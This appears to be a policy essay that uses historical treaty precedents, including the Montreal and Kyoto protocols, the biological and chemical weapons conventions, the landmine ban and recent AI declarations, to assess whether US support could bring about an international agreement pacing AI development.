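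The argument for the comparison is that an AI agreement would not need to copy a nuclear one in every respect. Hatz reviewed 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history and found that they often use it as a source of concepts and warnings, a use that does not require the technologies to be alike. In one of those works, Mauricio Baker argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. Advanced chips resemble bomb material in one useful way, since few factories can make them.

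AI also gives rivals one reason for restraint that nuclear bombs did not. A government that builds an AI system it can't control may be the first to suffer, whereas a bomb in storage does not usually threaten its owner. If both governments believed this, American support could be more effective than it was with the Soviet Union, but many people in both governments do not believe it yet.

The slow pace of nuclear diplomacy is a reason not to imitate it closely. The SALT I talks lasted two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. Even at the slow end of the estimates Barnett cites, algorithmic progress over that time would let developers reach the same capability with about one sixteenth of the compute. A training limit that seemed strict when talks began could be almost useless by the time the two governments signed it, so they would need to agree early on how to lower it.

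## What agreements on other technologies show

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 agreement to protect the ozone layer, also had to set limits before anyone was sure how far countries needed to cut chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol therefore lets two-thirds of the members tighten an existing limit for everyone without a new round of ratifications. Under the original rules, that majority also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption. Industrial countries first promised to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the members replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000.

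The United States and China would probably not accept a pacing agreement that let other countries outvote them. They might accept a formula, such as one that cuts a compute threshold to a third of its level each year unless both countries agree to leave it unchanged. The yearly cut would offset the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms assumed in the earlier illustration.

### American leadership on the ozone layer

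The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps, but the main European producers, which were the United States' main competitors, did not. The American example had still had little effect on them by the mid-1980s, when world production was rising again.

In 1986 and 1987 the U.S. government pushed for an ozone treaty with a firm timetable. Richard Benedick, its lead negotiator, later argued that American leadership was vital to getting one, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). He was not a neutral judge, since he was assessing his own work. The case also shows that an administration can lead even if it starts out divided. Declassified records show strong disagreements within the Reagan administration, and Interior Secretary Donald Hodel reportedly suggested that people could protect themselves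 with hats and sunglasses. Reagan sided with the treaty's supporters, and the Senate approved it 83 to 0 in March 1988.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had long argued that the evidence was too weak to justify limits. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* says that American chemical companies' strength in developing alternatives helped push the United States into the lead. European officials suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty to create a market for its substitutes. DuPont also had reason to fear that Congress would restrict only American producers.

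Karpf and Sacks have similar suspicions about AI companies that call for pacing. The ozone treaty suggests that a rule can suit a large company and still be worth having. But DuPont could sell its customers a substitute for CFCs, whereas an AI company has no substitute for a more capable model. The U.S. government had also estimated that cutting CFCs, even alone, would benefit Americans far more than it cost, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma over CFCs, which made it easier for the government to support the treaty and for others to believe that support.

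### Trade limits and payments

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, partly to stop producers from escaping the limits by moving their factories (Centre for Public Impact, *The Montreal Protocol*). Such restrictions hurt an outsider more as membership grows. Suppose joining costs a country 10 and losing trade with each member costs it 1. The country then does better to join once there are more than ten members. If the U.S. market is as large as those of six ordinary members combined, then once the United States joins, only five others have to join before everyone else wants to. Scott Barrett, who found in a 1994 model that large coalitions usually fail, later used the Montreal Protocol as an example of how trade restrictions can make one succeed.

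The protocol's conditions for taking effect also reassured early members. At least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had to ratify it first. The United States consumed almost a third, so nearly all the others would have had to join for the protocol to take effect without it.

Poorer countries had less reason to join. In 1987 industrial countries accounted for about 90% of CFC consumption and almost all production, according to an oral history from ADST, which collects American diplomats' recollections. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. At a 1990 meeting, the members agreed to create a fund with $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million if both countries joined. The U.S. government had resisted the fund until shortly before the meeting. China joined in 1991 and India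 in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $3 billion of work, according to the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency.

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and they have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. The best-known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Using air samples from South Korea and Japan, they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Air samples from neighbouring countries can't reveal a secret AI training run, so a similar breach of a pacing agreement could last much longer.

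Members of a pacing agreement could copy the trade limits by selling advanced chips only to one another, but the United States would have to relax its controls on chip sales to China once China joined.

### Kyoto after the Americans left

Climate negotiators tried to build on Montreal's success with the Kyoto Protocol, but the U.S. Senate set its conditions for approving a treaty before they had finished. The Senate passed *S. Res. 98* (1997), usually called the Byrd-Hagel resolution, by 95 votes to none on 25 July, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*. As a senator summarised it in a floor speech published by GovInfo, the Senate would not approve a treaty that excluded developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy.

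Fletcher (1998) explains in *Global Climate Change Treaty* that the agreement negotiators reached on 11 December imposed binding cuts only on industrial countries. China and India had no limits. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001. In Putnam's terms, the American negotiators had accepted a deal outside their win-set, the range of agreements that the Senate had indicated in advance it would ratify.

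Other governments continued with the Kyoto Protocol after the United States left. Like the Montreal Protocol, Kyoto needed a minimum number of members and a minimum share of emissions to take effect. The required share was 55% of industrial countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, of which the United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for about 17%. Without the United States, the others could reach 55% only if Russia joined, which gave Russia a veto. The European Union agreed in May 2004 to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005. The American exit therefore delayed the agreement and gave the next-largest participant more bargaining power, but did not prevent the agreement from taking effect.

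The protocol achieved far less than its supporters had hoped. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving. Its environment minister argued that an agreement could not work without the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were over 50% higher in 2012 than in 1990. China accounted for much of the increase, so American membership alone would not have prevented it.

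The Senate voted 83–0 for the Montreal Protocol and 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto. Montreal was cheap and also limited competitors, while Kyoto looked expensive and set no limits on China. The votes suggest that senators would ask how much a pacing agreement would cost the United States and whether it would bind competitors. A treaty that slowed American AI companies without binding China would fail both of the conditions the Senate set in 1997.

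### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, published by the Office of the Historian, formalised the decision and told officials to stop treating chemical and biological warfare as one category. The United States would keep chemical weapons to deter attacks and retaliate.

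His advisers doubted that biological weapons were of much military use to a country with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also relatively cheap, so an American programme might have encouraged poorer countries to build their own. Renouncing them was a weak signal in Fearon's terms, since even a hostile government might have given up weapons it did not need.

It nonetheless seems to have helped the negotiations. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering chemical and biological weapons, but in March 1971 it accepted a separate one for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

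The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat did much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The U.S. government suspected a violation, but it learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

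Former Soviet scientists have said that they and their superiors assumed the United States was cheating too. If so, the Soviet Union did not believe the United States had kept its promise, even though it had. The case also supports Scher's view that informants are among the best ways to find a secret project, but the informant in this case came forward about 15 years after Biopreparat began.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a useful comparison because the United States and Russia both joined it and it has inspectors. The inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023. Inspectors could do less about undeclared weapons. In 2018, for example, Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, which Russia denied. Inspectors in a pacing agreement would have the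 same difficulty with undeclared chips.

### The inspections Washington rejected

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol on compliance in 1995. By late July 2001, their chairman had produced a draft, and more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had just supported it as the basis for a final decision. The American representative, Donald Mahley, rejected it on 25 July. In a statement published by International Information Programs (2001), a U.S. government information service, he noted that the talks had taken six and a half years and 23 sessions. The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

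*Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001) lists the American objections to the protocol, which were that it might expose biodefence preparations, reveal companies' trade secrets and weaken export controls. American officials would probably raise all of them again if a pacing agreement let Chinese inspectors into a data centre. The objections have some merit, since inspectors can be spies, but American chemical companies had accepted international inspections only a few years before the 2001 objections.

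The European Union, Japan, Brazil and several others expressed disappointment, while China and India made no individual comment (Rissanen, 2001, *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*). No group of states went on to adopt the protocol without the United States. In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether, and the uproar forced the members to suspend their review conference (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

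This is fairly strong but not conclusive evidence that American opposition can stop a verification agreement, because some participants seemed to want a weaker convention and the talks might have deadlocked anyway. The convention still had no inspectors in September 2025, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce it with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. By making that offer for biology, the administration at least accepted that new tools might solve an old verification problem, which makes its refusal to support similar tools for AI harder to explain.

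### A landmine ban without the great powers

Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines got around such opposition. UN talks in the mid-1990s had produced only modest limits because every participant had to agree. In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed it, and the treaty took effect in March 1999, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

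The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. President Clinton championed a ban early on, but his administration wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States nonetheless stopped producing new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and became the largest funder of mine clearance. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

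The Mine Ban Treaty shows that middle powers can create a widely observed rule without American membership. This was easier for landmines than it would be for AI, because each member could get much of the benefit from its own actions. Clearing minefields saves a country's own farmers whether or not Russia does the same, but a country that stops its own AI research gets no comparable benefit if the leading companies are somewhere else.

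In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Baltic exits took effect on 27 December, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. The treaty does not let Ukraine leave while it is at war. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, but the other members said it could not do so.

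The treaty had 166 members before these exits. Lebanon joined in May 2026, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty, Reinforcing International Norm in Challenging Times* (2026).

The Mine Ban Treaty now has 162 members. The five countries that left all border Russia, though Norway also borders Russia and has stayed. U.S. membership probably would not have kept the five in, because they were worried about Russia's mines. A pacing agreement without China would give the United States a similar reason to leave.

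Governments have not yet managed to repeat the Ottawa approach for AI weapons. In November 2026 a UN arms conference failed to agree on a mandate for a treaty on autonomous weapons because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

### Declarations on AI

The closest precedents are the AI declarations that Washington led or joined. In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit. The signatories agreed that the most capable models might cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together, but accepted no limits on development. Britain organised the summit, so China's signature is little evidence of American influence.

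The United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, which the members adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. It called for safe and trustworthy AI and wider access to its benefits. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. That July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build and use AI. Neither resolution was binding or covered military AI, so the two governments could support each other's texts while giving up almost nothing.

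Agreement on military AI was harder to reach. In February 2023, the United States presented a Political Declaration at a conference in The Hague. According to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, it asks states to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command. By late November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*. A year later, 58 had. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) called it a blueprint for a growing consensus, but not a binding treaty or a detailed framework.

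The South China Morning Post noted that the supporters included many American allies but not China. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that China and Russia may have objected more to the American authorship than to the content. There is some evidence for this. China signed a separate call for responsible military AI at the same conference in The Hague, which the Dutch government had organised. But American authorship cannot be the whole explanation, because the American text was more detailed and China co-sponsored an American resolution a year later.

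After Trump returned to office, the United States seems to have stopped paying attention to the Political Declaration, which it had sponsored. The conferences that began in The Hague continued. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a plan at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China both declined. American support may therefore have brought in some allies, though by then the text had also changed and relations between the United States and Europe had worsened.

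### Comparing the cases

The table covers these cases and two of the nuclear treaties. "Main rival" means the country or bloc whose restraint mattered most to the United States.

| Agreement | U.S. support | Inducements | Verification | Main rival | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Public pledge, then treaty | None | Each side's own instruments | Soviet Union joined | Yes |
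| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Treaty | Civil nuclear technology | Inspectors in states without nuclear weapons | Soviet Union joined | Mostly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unilateral renunciation, then treaty | Very few | None | Soviet Union joined | Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Treaty | Trade limits and payments | National reports and air samples | European Community joined, then China | Yes, with one large breach |
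| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Treaty | Trade limits | Inspectors | Russia joined | Mostly |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Signed, never ratified | Emissions trading | National reports and expert reviews | China joined without a limit | In force, but Canada left |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | None | Help with clearance | National reports | Russia and China stayed out | Mostly, with five exits |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Rejected | Technical cooperation | Declarations and visits | No agreement to join | Never adopted |
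| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Political commitment | None | None | China joined | No limits to break |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Led a political commitment | None | None | China stayed out | Lost momentum |
| UN resolution, 2024 | Led a non-binding resolution | None | None | China co-sponsored it | No limits to break |

Whenever the main rival accepted a real limit on its own conduct, the United States accepted one too. American speeches and non-binding texts attracted allies, and sometimes China, but only to promises that required little of them. Rivals joined some agreements without payments or trade limits, so inducements do not seem essential. Inducements mattered most for countries that had done little to cause the problem and had to give up cheap technology to solve it.

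Verification may matter more for getting countries to comply with an agreement than for getting them to join. The Soviet Union joined the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, and violated it on a huge scale. It also joined the Partial Test Ban, which the United States could monitor from outside Soviet territory, and largely complied. The two bans differed in other ways, however. For example, the test ban still let the Soviet Union develop nuclear weapons through underground testing.

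The table's 11 well-known cases can support only a tentative pattern. Several are closely related, and the four yes-or-no factors (U.S. support, inducements, verification and the rival's participation) can combine in 16 ways. The table also leaves out proposals that never reached a negotiation. If the United States supported many of those, the table makes U.S. support look more effective than it was.

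The United States also tends to support agreements that require little sacrifice, and such agreements are easier for everyone to keep. Cutting CFCs and giving up biological weapons were both fairly small sacrifices for the United States, which may explain its support as well as much of the agreements' success. Cases in which a new president changed the American position are more informative, because the subject stayed the same. After the United States withdrew its support, the biological weapons protocol collapsed, Kyoto went ahead in a weaker form, and fewer countries endorsed the later text on military AI. American support therefore seems to affect what other countries do, but none of these reversals shows that it could persuade a rival to give up a technology that both countries want as much as they want frontier AI.
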